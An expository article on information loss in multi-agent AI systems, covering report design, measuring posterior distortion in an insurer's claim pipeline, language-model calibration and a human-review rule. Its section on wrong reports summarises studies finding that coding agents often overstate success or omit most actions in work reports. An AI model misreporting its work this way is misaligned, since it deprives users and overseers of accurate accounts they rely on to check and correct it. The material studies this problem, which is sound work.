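| Log-loss distortion before any check | 0.45 bits | 0.95 bits |
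| Average checks to finish | 23.3 | 0.95 |
| Most checks to finish | 1,023 | 1 |

Before any checks, the machine report has lower distortion than the shelf report, whether we measure distortion by log loss or by the rate of wrong decisions. But the shelf report is much better if the coordinator has to answer every request correctly.

Log loss treats an unknown shelf as ten bits of uncertainty, because ten questions could find it if each ruled out half of the remaining shelves. But each check covers only one shelf, so finding it takes about 512 checks on average. If the coordinator could ask questions that halved the search instead, the machine report would leave an average of only 0.45 questions per request, and distortion would rank the reports correctly. Distortion measures how much uncertainty the reports leave, but the work of recovering the shelf also depends on how the coordinator can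 search the records.

Small changes to the machine report don't solve the problem. Theorem 4 also implies that any ten-bit report with an immediate failure rate within half a percentage point of the minimum will still fail in at least 3.6 percent of cases if the coordinator can make at most 100 checks per request.

The machine report is still the better choice if the coordinator can't return to the records, or if a wrong answer costs less than about 21 checks. In the second case, the company would save money by accepting the occasional bad guess.

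### When the coordinator can open the full record

The difference between the two reports shrinks if the coordinator can open the full record and see the shelf number at once. Suppose opening the record takes as much work as c checks. With the machine report, the coordinator opens the record in one of 22 cases, which averages c/22 checks. With the shelf report, it makes one check in 21 of 22 cases, which averages 21/22. The machine report therefore leaves less work on average whenever opening the record takes less work than 21 checks.

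If reading the full record takes as much work as 10 checks, recovery from the machine report takes an average of 0.45 checks, less than half as many as from the shelf report. If a full read takes as much work as 50 checks, the average rises to 2.3, which is more than for the shelf report but far fewer than the 23.3 needed to search shelf by shelf. The example is therefore most relevant to systems whose records take a lot of work to read in full or allow only narrow queries.

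However, full-record access doesn't always eliminate the difference in remaining work. In Corollary 3, the information is spread over many sources, and one read reveals everything about one source. Suppose there are 100 sources, each with a 10 percent chance of having a usable resource, and the coordinator needs one resource from any of them. Each source has a specialist that can send one bit.

Each specialist could report whether one particular resource is available, which is true one time in a thousand. In 9.5 percent of cases, at least one specialist will report an available resource, and no other set of one-bit reports lets the coordinator finish immediately more often. In the other cases, the coordinator has to search the sources, and it needs 9.1 reads on average across all cases. If the specialists instead report only whether they have any resource, the coordinator can almost never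 finish immediately, but it never needs more than one read. Ao and colleagues show that the ratio between the numbers of reads needed with the two kinds of report can grow without limit in larger versions of this problem.

### What should each specialist report?

The two kinds of report in Corollary 3 are examples of a more general result. Theorem 2 covers plans that draw on several independent sources, where the coordinator can read any source in full and must always reach the correct answer. For a wide range of requirements, the designer of such a plan has to consider only two forms of report for each source.

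A location report names the most likely resources and uses one remaining message for every other case, including when nothing is available. A status report has one message for "nothing available" and another for "something available, but not named". If the specialist has more than two messages, a status report uses the extra ones to name the most likely resources. The location report makes the coordinator more likely to finish immediately, while the status report prevents it from searching empty sources.

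Identical specialists sometimes need to send different forms. Suppose each of four sources has nothing available 40 percent of the time, and otherwise has one of three resources, with probabilities of 30, 15 and 15 percent. The coordinator needs one resource, and each specialist can send one bit. The formula in Corollary 2 gives the following average numbers of reads:

| Reports | Average reads |
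|---|---|
| Four location reports | 0.50 |
| One status report and three location reports | 0.47 |
| Four status reports | 0.97 |

Giving one specialist a different reporting rule helps slightly here. Ao and colleagues also compared 207,632 report designs by computer on small problems, and the best designs matched their predictions.

Even the number of reads can be a poor measure of recovery work when some records take more work to read than others. In another calculation, Ao and colleagues considered 24 sources. Twelve took 1 unit of work each to read, and each could cover one unit of a shortage. The other 12 took 10 units of work each, and each could cover two units of a shortage. With the design that minimized total reading work, recovery took an average of 5.8 units of work. When the coordinator minimized the number of reads instead, the average was 11.6 units, even with reports redesigned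 to suit that goal.

Halving the recovery work reduced the total by only about 4 percent, because the specialists had to spend 132 units of work inspecting all the sources before writing their reports. A system that inspects everything first may benefit more from inspections that take less work than from better reports.

### Trials with language agents

Ao and colleagues also tested the theory with agents based on a language-model coding assistant. The agents had to assign resources in simulated service problems with four, six or eight sources. Each agent started with a fresh context, and nobody gave it a search procedure or corrected its mistakes. A separate program checked every answer.

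In the first trial, each source could cover the same amount of work. The agents got all 24 assignments right, including the three in which no valid assignment existed. A test that measured only accuracy would have rated the reports equally, but they required different numbers of reads. The combination recommended by the theory took 0.21 to 0.75 fewer reads per assignment than location reports alone, and 0.08 to 1.08 fewer than status reports alone. These are 95 percent intervals based on four cases in each of six settings, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

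The second trial had 12 assignments in which the sources differed in capacity and in how much work they took to read. The agents again got every answer right, and the amount of work again differed.

A third trial tested whether a reviewer needs access to the sources. Ao and colleagues selected eight of the first 24 cases in advance. Reviewers that could only reread the reports got five of the eight right, while those that could also request the source records got all eight right.

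According to Ao and colleagues, the decisions made without source access already used the reports as well as possible, so the errors came from missing information (achievable risk). The result fits Corollary 9 of the March version, but eight cases are too few to estimate how much source access helps in general. All three trials also used small artificial problems with known correct answers.

### Recovery costs in other systems

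Research on single agents provides independent evidence that agents with similar success rates can need different amounts of work to recover missing information. Agents that work on long tasks often shorten their history to save space, and may later have to look up what they removed. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (Shuyu Liu, 2026) measured this extra work in planning tasks with a limit of 24 turns.

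When Liu cut the history to a fifth of its length by dropping older turns, GPT-5.5 completed 85 percent of tasks, compared with 80 percent with the full history. The difference was not statistically significant. But the average number of retrieval calls rose from 21.0 to 63.9, while the number of calls that carried out the task stayed about the same. Retrieval increased in all six combinations of model and task type that Liu tested.

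Liu also tried a summary of the same length that kept the important facts. It avoided most of the extra retrieval, so two equally short histories left the agent with very different amounts of work. In another test, replacing useful details in the shortened history with irrelevant ones increased retrieval by 57 percent but did not significantly change completion.

In ALFWorld, a second environment, agents could directly observe the relevant facts again, and dropping older turns caused no surge in retrieval. As with the shelves, the amount of extra work depended on how easily the agent could recover the missing information.

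*Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared 65 ways of shortening an agent's history in nearly 35,000 runs on coding and command-line tasks. With one Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, clearing old tool results cut token use to 57 percent of the original and barely changed the success rate. Summarizing the history cut token use to 59 percent but lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. On the command-line tasks, some methods used about a third as many tokens as the full history but took 20 to 80 percent longer.

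These studies show that token counts can fail to reflect both failures and extra work when an agent has to act on shortened information. They involved one agent and its own history, so they don't test the two forms of report in Theorem 2.

One alternative is to judge a shortened text by what the agent does next. *CoACT* (2026) trains a model to shorten the output of coding tools while keeping the agent's next action the same. This reduced total token use by an average of 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified, with success rates close to the original agent's. The next action is more relevant than length, but it covers only one step. A detail that doesn't affect that step may take a lot of work to recover later, like the shelf number in Theorem 4.

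### When reports are wrong

The revision assumes that every report is accurate, even if incomplete. If a report is wrong, needing little recovery work can be a bad sign. Suppose the two people in the calendar example share a free slot, but the first specialist reports the wrong row. The coordinator checks the slot where the reported row and column meet, finds that the first person is busy, and wrongly concludes after this one check that no meeting is possible. We can therefore compare recovery work only between systems whose final decisions are equally reliable.

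Reports by real coding agents often don't meet this assumption. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with records of the work they described and found that 37 percent contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. In a separate collection of 339 such claims, 69 percent overstated the success of the work, for example by saying a repair was complete when nothing in the records established this.

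Yang and colleagues also measured the work that followed when a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. Resolving it took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. These figures leave out false claims that nobody noticed, which took no time to resolve but may have done more damage.

Omissions are even more common than false claims. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 coding sessions and found that the agent's final report mentioned only about one in eleven of its actions. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so a sentence about editing five files would count as covering only one edit. The share of actions mentioned did not depend on whether the session later needed human correction, as we would expect if many of the omitted actions didn't matter to the user. That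 share is therefore a poor way to find the sessions that need checking.

A coordinator that returns to the records only when the reports leave a question open will miss errors in reports that appear to settle the question. To catch them, it would also have to check some cases that seem finished, and the recovery cost in the revision's theorems does not include those checks.

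## How could posterior distortion be measured in a working system?

Posterior distortion compares true posteriors, which nobody knows in a working system. A company can still estimate how much information its agents lose when they communicate if it has past cases where it eventually learned the right answer.

Suppose an insurer uses three agents to review claims. The first reads the claim file and summarizes it, the second writes an assessment of the summary, and the third reads only the assessment and decides whether to pay. The insurer also has 1,000 old claims that investigators later found valid or invalid.

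### A procedure for one pipeline

The insurer could proceed in five steps:

1. For each claim, save the file as it stood on the day of the decision, together with anything the agents looked up. This is H, the evidence.
2. Run the agents and save everything the third agent could see when it decided. This is M, the terminal state.
3. Give a model H and ask for the probability that the claim is valid. This model is the full-information reader. In a separate chat, give the same model only M and ask the same question. In this chat it is the terminal reader.
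4. Score both forecasts against the investigators' finding, and subtract the full-information reader's penalty from the terminal reader's.
5. Average this gap over all the claims, and bootstrap it to find the margin of error.

To bootstrap the gap, the insurer draws 1,000 claims at random from its 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. It does this several thousand times and takes the range of the middle 95 percent of the results. Chu and Shen used 5,000 repetitions for their main comparison in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*. The two forecasts for a claim must stay together in every draw, and so must repeated runs on the same claim, or the result will look more precise than it is.

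A small sample may be too imprecise to detect a gap. If the average gap is 0.10 nats and the gaps for single claims have a standard deviation of 0.8, then 1,000 claims give a 95 percent interval of about 0.05 to 0.15. With 100 claims, the interval is about −0.06 to 0.26, so the insurer couldn't tell whether its agents had lost any information.

A few extreme forecasts can also dominate log loss. Chu and Shen raised any probability below one in a million to that level, which limits the penalty to 13.8 nats. They gave unusable answers the same penalty. One such penalty adds 0.014 nats to an average over 1,000 claims. The insurer should therefore also calculate the gap with the Brier score and with its own losses.

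Claims with known outcomes are a biased sample, because insurers tend to investigate claims that look suspicious and may never learn whether a refused claim was valid if the customer accepted the refusal. Fully investigating a random sample of claims would avoid this bias.

### Why the score gap is not the distortion

The procedure would measure posterior distortion exactly if both readers were ideal. Let f_H be the full-information reader's forecast and f_M the terminal reader's. By the definition of the divergence D, their average penalties are V(H) + E[D(π_H, f_H)] and V(M) + E[D(π_M, f_M)]. Subtracting the first from the second and applying Theorem 8 gives

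score gap = E[D(π_H, π_M)] + E[D(π_M, f_M)] − E[D(π_H, f_H)]

The first term is posterior distortion, and the second and third are the forecasting errors of the terminal reader and the full-information reader, respectively. A bad terminal reader makes the agents' messages look worse than they are, while a bad full-information reader makes them look better.

Suppose that for half the claims the full file implies a 90 percent chance that the claim is valid, and for the other half a 10 percent chance. As with the relay in the supplier example, the assessment reverses the finding one time in ten, so the correct probability that a claim is valid is 82 percent after a favorable assessment and 18 percent after an unfavorable one. The rows below differ only in their readers, and the distortion is 0.146 nats in every row. A reader who forecasts a probability p after favorable evidence forecasts 1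 − p after unfavorable evidence.

| Full-information reader (correct: 90%) | Terminal reader (correct: 82%) | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 0.146 nats |
| 90% | 90% | 0.176 nats |
| 70% | 82% | 0.030 nats |
| 60% | 82% | −0.080 nats |

In the last row, the agents lost information, but the insurer would conclude that they had improved the evidence, because the full-information reader used the file so badly that the lossy assessment was more useful to it.

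In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025), He, Narayan and colleagues had small models summarize long documents and larger models answer questions from the summaries. On LongHealth, a set of questions about patient records, systems using summaries from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored up to 4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o alone. The summaries added no evidence, so the gain must have come from making the records easier to use.

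Measuring the divergence between the two readers' forecasts doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the agents pass on the file's finding perfectly, but the full-information reader gives 60 percent where the terminal reader correctly gives 90. The divergence is 0.311 nats, although the agents lost nothing. If both readers overlook the same page of the file, their forecasts may agree exactly even when the assessment leaves that page out.

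Divergence still has a practical advantage because the insurer can calculate it before knowing a claim's outcome. A large value is a reason to look at the claim, but the insurer needs outcomes to tell which forecast was better.

### Separating lost from misused information

Swapping the readers can show whether a poor result comes from the messages or from the model that reads them. Suppose the insurer repeats the test with a stronger model and gets these average log losses, in nats:

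| Reader | From the file | From the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday model | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Stronger model | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The stronger model's score shows that a model can achieve an average loss of 0.38 using only the assessment. Apart from sampling error, at least 0.17 of the everyday model's 0.55 is therefore excess risk. The insurer should change the model that makes the decision before it rewrites the assessments. If the stronger model had also scored 0.55 from the assessment, missing information would be the more likely cause, although both models could have misread it in the same way.

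The distortion may be larger than the 0.02 nats estimated from the table. Both models may have missed something in the file that an ideal reader would have used, in which case V(H) is lower than 0.36. Old claims with known outcomes can't rule this out. The insurer would need some invented claims for which it knows the correct probabilities, like the tasks Chu and Shen used.

Another useful test is to give a reader both the file and the assessment. An ideal reader would do no better with both than with the file alone, so if a real model does better, the assessment is helping it use evidence it already had.

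The insurer can also find where the loss increases by giving the reader each message in turn. If the average loss is 0.42 from the file, 0.43 from the first agent's summary and 0.55 from the second agent's assessment, the insurer should examine the second agent first. Before relying on these differences, the insurer should recalibrate the reader separately for each kind of text, using claims excluded from the final test. This removes errors such as general overconfidence, but it can't correct a reader that overlooks a relevant fact.

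### Are language models' probabilities good enough?

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it assigns an 80 percent probability happen about 80 percent of the time. The insurer can get probabilities from a model by asking it for a number or by reading the probabilities it assigns to its answer tokens. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating the two measures as interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on the other.

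Stated confidence is much more reliable in some models than in others. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that a model had no way of answering, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model gave its answer and the probability that it was right. The average squared error of that probability ranged from 0.103 for the best models to 0.367 for the worst. Guessing at random and always stating 25 percent would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

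Token probabilities depend heavily on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had already given and changed only the text preceding them. The average token score of the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of 20 model-dataset combinations, this change reversed which looked better calibrated, token probabilities or stated confidence. The insurer should therefore word the question identically for both readers and change only the evidence.

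Token probability is also a poor measure of how likely a claim is to be valid once the model's reasoning points to an answer. The model can then easily predict that answer from the reasoning text, whether or not the answer is correct. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that, in models that handle both images and text, the probability of the final answer rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers as the reasoning went on.

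Calibration can also vary by language. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy on exam questions in African languages was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, the two measures were about equally well calibrated. If the insurer's first agent summarized a Swahili file in English, the two readers would work in different languages, and the score gap would include any difference in calibration between those languages.

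The insurer can also check whether a model's probabilities are coherent, which doesn't require outcomes. For example, if storm and wear are the only possible causes of some damage, then

P(valid) = P(storm) × P(valid | storm) + P(wear) × P(valid | wear)

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for probabilities of this kind in separate calls. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within 2 percentage points of satisfying the equation. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially inconsistent on some problems, and rewording the questions didn't remove the inconsistency.

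In every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so the check can flag forecasts that need a second look. A forecast can pass the check and still be inaccurate. Potash knew the exact probabilities, and GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from those probabilities about four times as much as from the model's other answers.

A model can also fail simpler checks, such as whether its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B missed this total by 0.293 when measured by token probabilities and by 0.122 when measured by the probabilities it stated.

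Models are more coherent when they can see their earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for related forecasts of future events. In separate chats, the forecasts usually broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios. Within one chat, the share fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The insurer can't use a single chat for its two readers, because the terminal reader would then have seen the file.

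Filbry and colleagues also tested how well models update probabilities as evidence arrives, using a made-up world of proteins where they could calculate the correct posterior. Models that answered without reasoning were far from it. With reasoning, recent models came close on the simple version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on a harder version once it could run code. The prompt gave these models every relevant probability, but a claim file doesn't state how often a late report or a missing receipt goes with fraud, so the insurer's reader would have to estimate this itself.

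Current models' forecasts can therefore be useful, but the insurer shouldn't treat them as true posteriors. Where it can, it should run the comparison with both stated and token probabilities, and distrust any conclusion that depends on which it uses.

### Measuring summaries without known outcomes

Many companies don't have 1,000 cases with known answers. He and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need them. It estimates the mutual information between a document X and its summary Z, using N documents and K summaries of each:

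Î(X; Z) = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σⱼ [log p(zᵢⱼ | xᵢ) − log((1/N) Σₗ p(zᵢⱼ | xₗ))]

Here zᵢⱼ is the j-th summary of document i, and p(z | x) is the probability that a model generates summary z from document x. The formula compares the summary's probability given its own document with its average probability across all N documents. A summary that is equally probable given every document scores zero.

The estimate can't exceed log N, because the summary's average probability across the N documents includes its probability given its own document, and so is at least 1/N of that probability. With the 20 documents that He and colleagues used for three of their datasets, the maximum is about 3.0 nats. A summary reaches this maximum if it makes clear which of the 20 documents it came from, and the estimate doesn't reflect any further information the summary preserves. On FinanceBench, which uses company filings,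 the estimate stopped rising at models with only 3 billion parameters.

The measure also counts information about the document, whereas posterior distortion concerns information about the answer. Suppose the insurer's first agent wrote only the claim number. This would identify the file and earn the maximum score, but the next agent would learn nothing about whether the claim was valid. If half of 20 claims were valid and the evidence settled each one, the single word "valid" or "invalid" would score only 0.69 nats, even though it would contain everything needed for the decision. He and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the summarizing model the question in advance on most tasks, but the formula still doesn't measure whether the summary helps answer it.

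The experiments covered LongHealth, FinanceBench, scientific papers (QASPER), chat histories (WildChat) and web pages (FineWeb). Larger models generally wrote better and often shorter summaries. In one comparison, a Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters was 1.6 times as accurate as one with 1.5 billion. Its summaries were 4.6 times as concise and conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token, so the total information per summary rose by only about a fifth. The ceiling may have hidden part of the increase.

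He and colleagues also told the models to write three, six or nine sentences. On LongHealth and FinanceBench, this changed the length of the summaries but hardly affected their accuracy or the estimated information. Length was therefore a poor guide to quality, and shorter summaries weren't always better. On WildChat, larger Llama models wrote longer summaries that were also more useful.

On FineWeb, the estimate accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in how well a model could predict reference answers from the summaries. It is probably most useful when later questions could concern any part of a document. For a single known decision, such as whether to pay a claim, checking outcomes is a much better test.

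### Answers that nobody can list in advance

Theorem 8 doesn't cover letters, plans and research reports. For these, one option is to measure how well a model predicts a reference answer. He et al. did this on WildChat and FineWeb with perplexity, which rises as the text becomes harder to predict. They compared perplexity given the summary with perplexity given the original text.

This is close to log loss applied to whole texts, but the score depends on the wording of the reference as well as its content. An equally good letter in different words would get no credit. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers, so the comparison partly measured how well the summaries helped a model predict GPT-4o-mini's writing.

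Another option is to keep a changing list of candidates. Filbry and colleagues did this for a game in which a model identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the model dropped animals that no longer fit, added new ones, and rated how well each animal matched the evidence. Scaling these ratings to add up to 1 turned them into probabilities. An insurer could treat the possible causes of a fire in the same way. Both readers would need the same list, with an "other" category in case the true cause was missing.

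For most documents, testing the decisions they contain would be simpler. The insurer could ask whether a settlement letter should offer repair or replacement, and which exclusions apply. Each question has a short list of answers, so the insurer can measure the distortion for each question. These measurements would leave out the letter's tone and anything the insurer didn't think to ask about.

### Is final accuracy enough?

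If the insurer has outcome data, it could count how many claims its system decides correctly. This is the better test for choosing between two finished systems, provided that it weights mistakes by their actual losses. It also doesn't require asking any model for a probability.

But accuracy doesn't show what to repair. Two systems might each decide 80 percent of claims correctly, with one making errors because its second agent leaves out the policy's exclusions and the other because its third agent ignores them. The first system needs a better assessment, and the other needs a better decision-maker. He and colleagues make the same point about summarizing systems, where developers who measure only accuracy have to try many pairs of models to find out which model is at fault.

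Researchers can also locate faults by reading records of agents' work and sorting the failures into types. A well-known taxonomy of this kind is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). Ao and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that failures often come from how designers specify and coordinate the agents rather than from the underlying model's limits.

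*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) identifies 20 types of failure in more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organizations. Earlier taxonomies, it notes, focused on agents with a common goal. Some lead agents submitted their work before others had replied, or reported that a document was missing when another agent had it. The researchers found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Final outcome scores missed many of these failures.

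A taxonomy shows what went wrong, which a distortion of 0.12 nats doesn't show. But how often a failure occurs doesn't show how much it affects decisions. An omission found in 30 percent of claims may never change a decision, while a different omission found in 1 percent may reverse the decision every time. The insurer could combine the two methods by having people first read and classify the transcripts of claims where the terminal reader did much worse than the full-information reader.

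### When to send a case to a person

A system that produces usable probabilities can also apply the review rule of Ao and colleagues, which Theorem 10 in the March version of their paper states exactly. Let R_a be the expected loss from the best automatic decision, given the information available, and R_h the expected loss from review, including the reviewer's time, delays and mistakes. The lowest average loss the system can achieve is

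E[min(R_a, R_h)]

and the system achieves it by sending a case to a person whenever R_a is greater than R_h. The proof is short. No policy can do better on any case than the smaller of the two losses, and this rule always chooses the smaller one.

Suppose an insurer loses $10,000 by paying an invalid claim and $4,000 by refusing a valid one, and human review costs $300. If p is the probability that the claim is valid, paying has an expected loss of 10,000 × (1 − p) and refusing has an expected loss of 4,000 × p. Both exceed $300 when p is between 7.5 and 97 percent, so a person should review those claims. If the losses were $500 and $200 instead, the better automatic decision would never have an expected loss above about $143, so no claim would be worth reviewing.

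Ao and colleagues reject fixed numbers of rounds. They also argue that disagreement between agents justifies review only if it leaves enough doubt about a decision with enough at stake.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities. If the third agent assigns a claim a probability of 98 percent when the correct figure is 90, the insurer pays it without review and takes an expected loss of $1,000 instead of $300. Recalibrating the agent on past claims would save money even if it changed none of the agent's decisions to pay or refuse.

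Review also limits the damage from lost information. Suppose the full files would support a probability of 99 percent for half the claims and 1 percent for the other half, but the assessments give every claim 50 percent. The average expected loss per claim then rises from $70 to $2,000 without review, but only to $300 with review, as long as the reviewer can open the original file.
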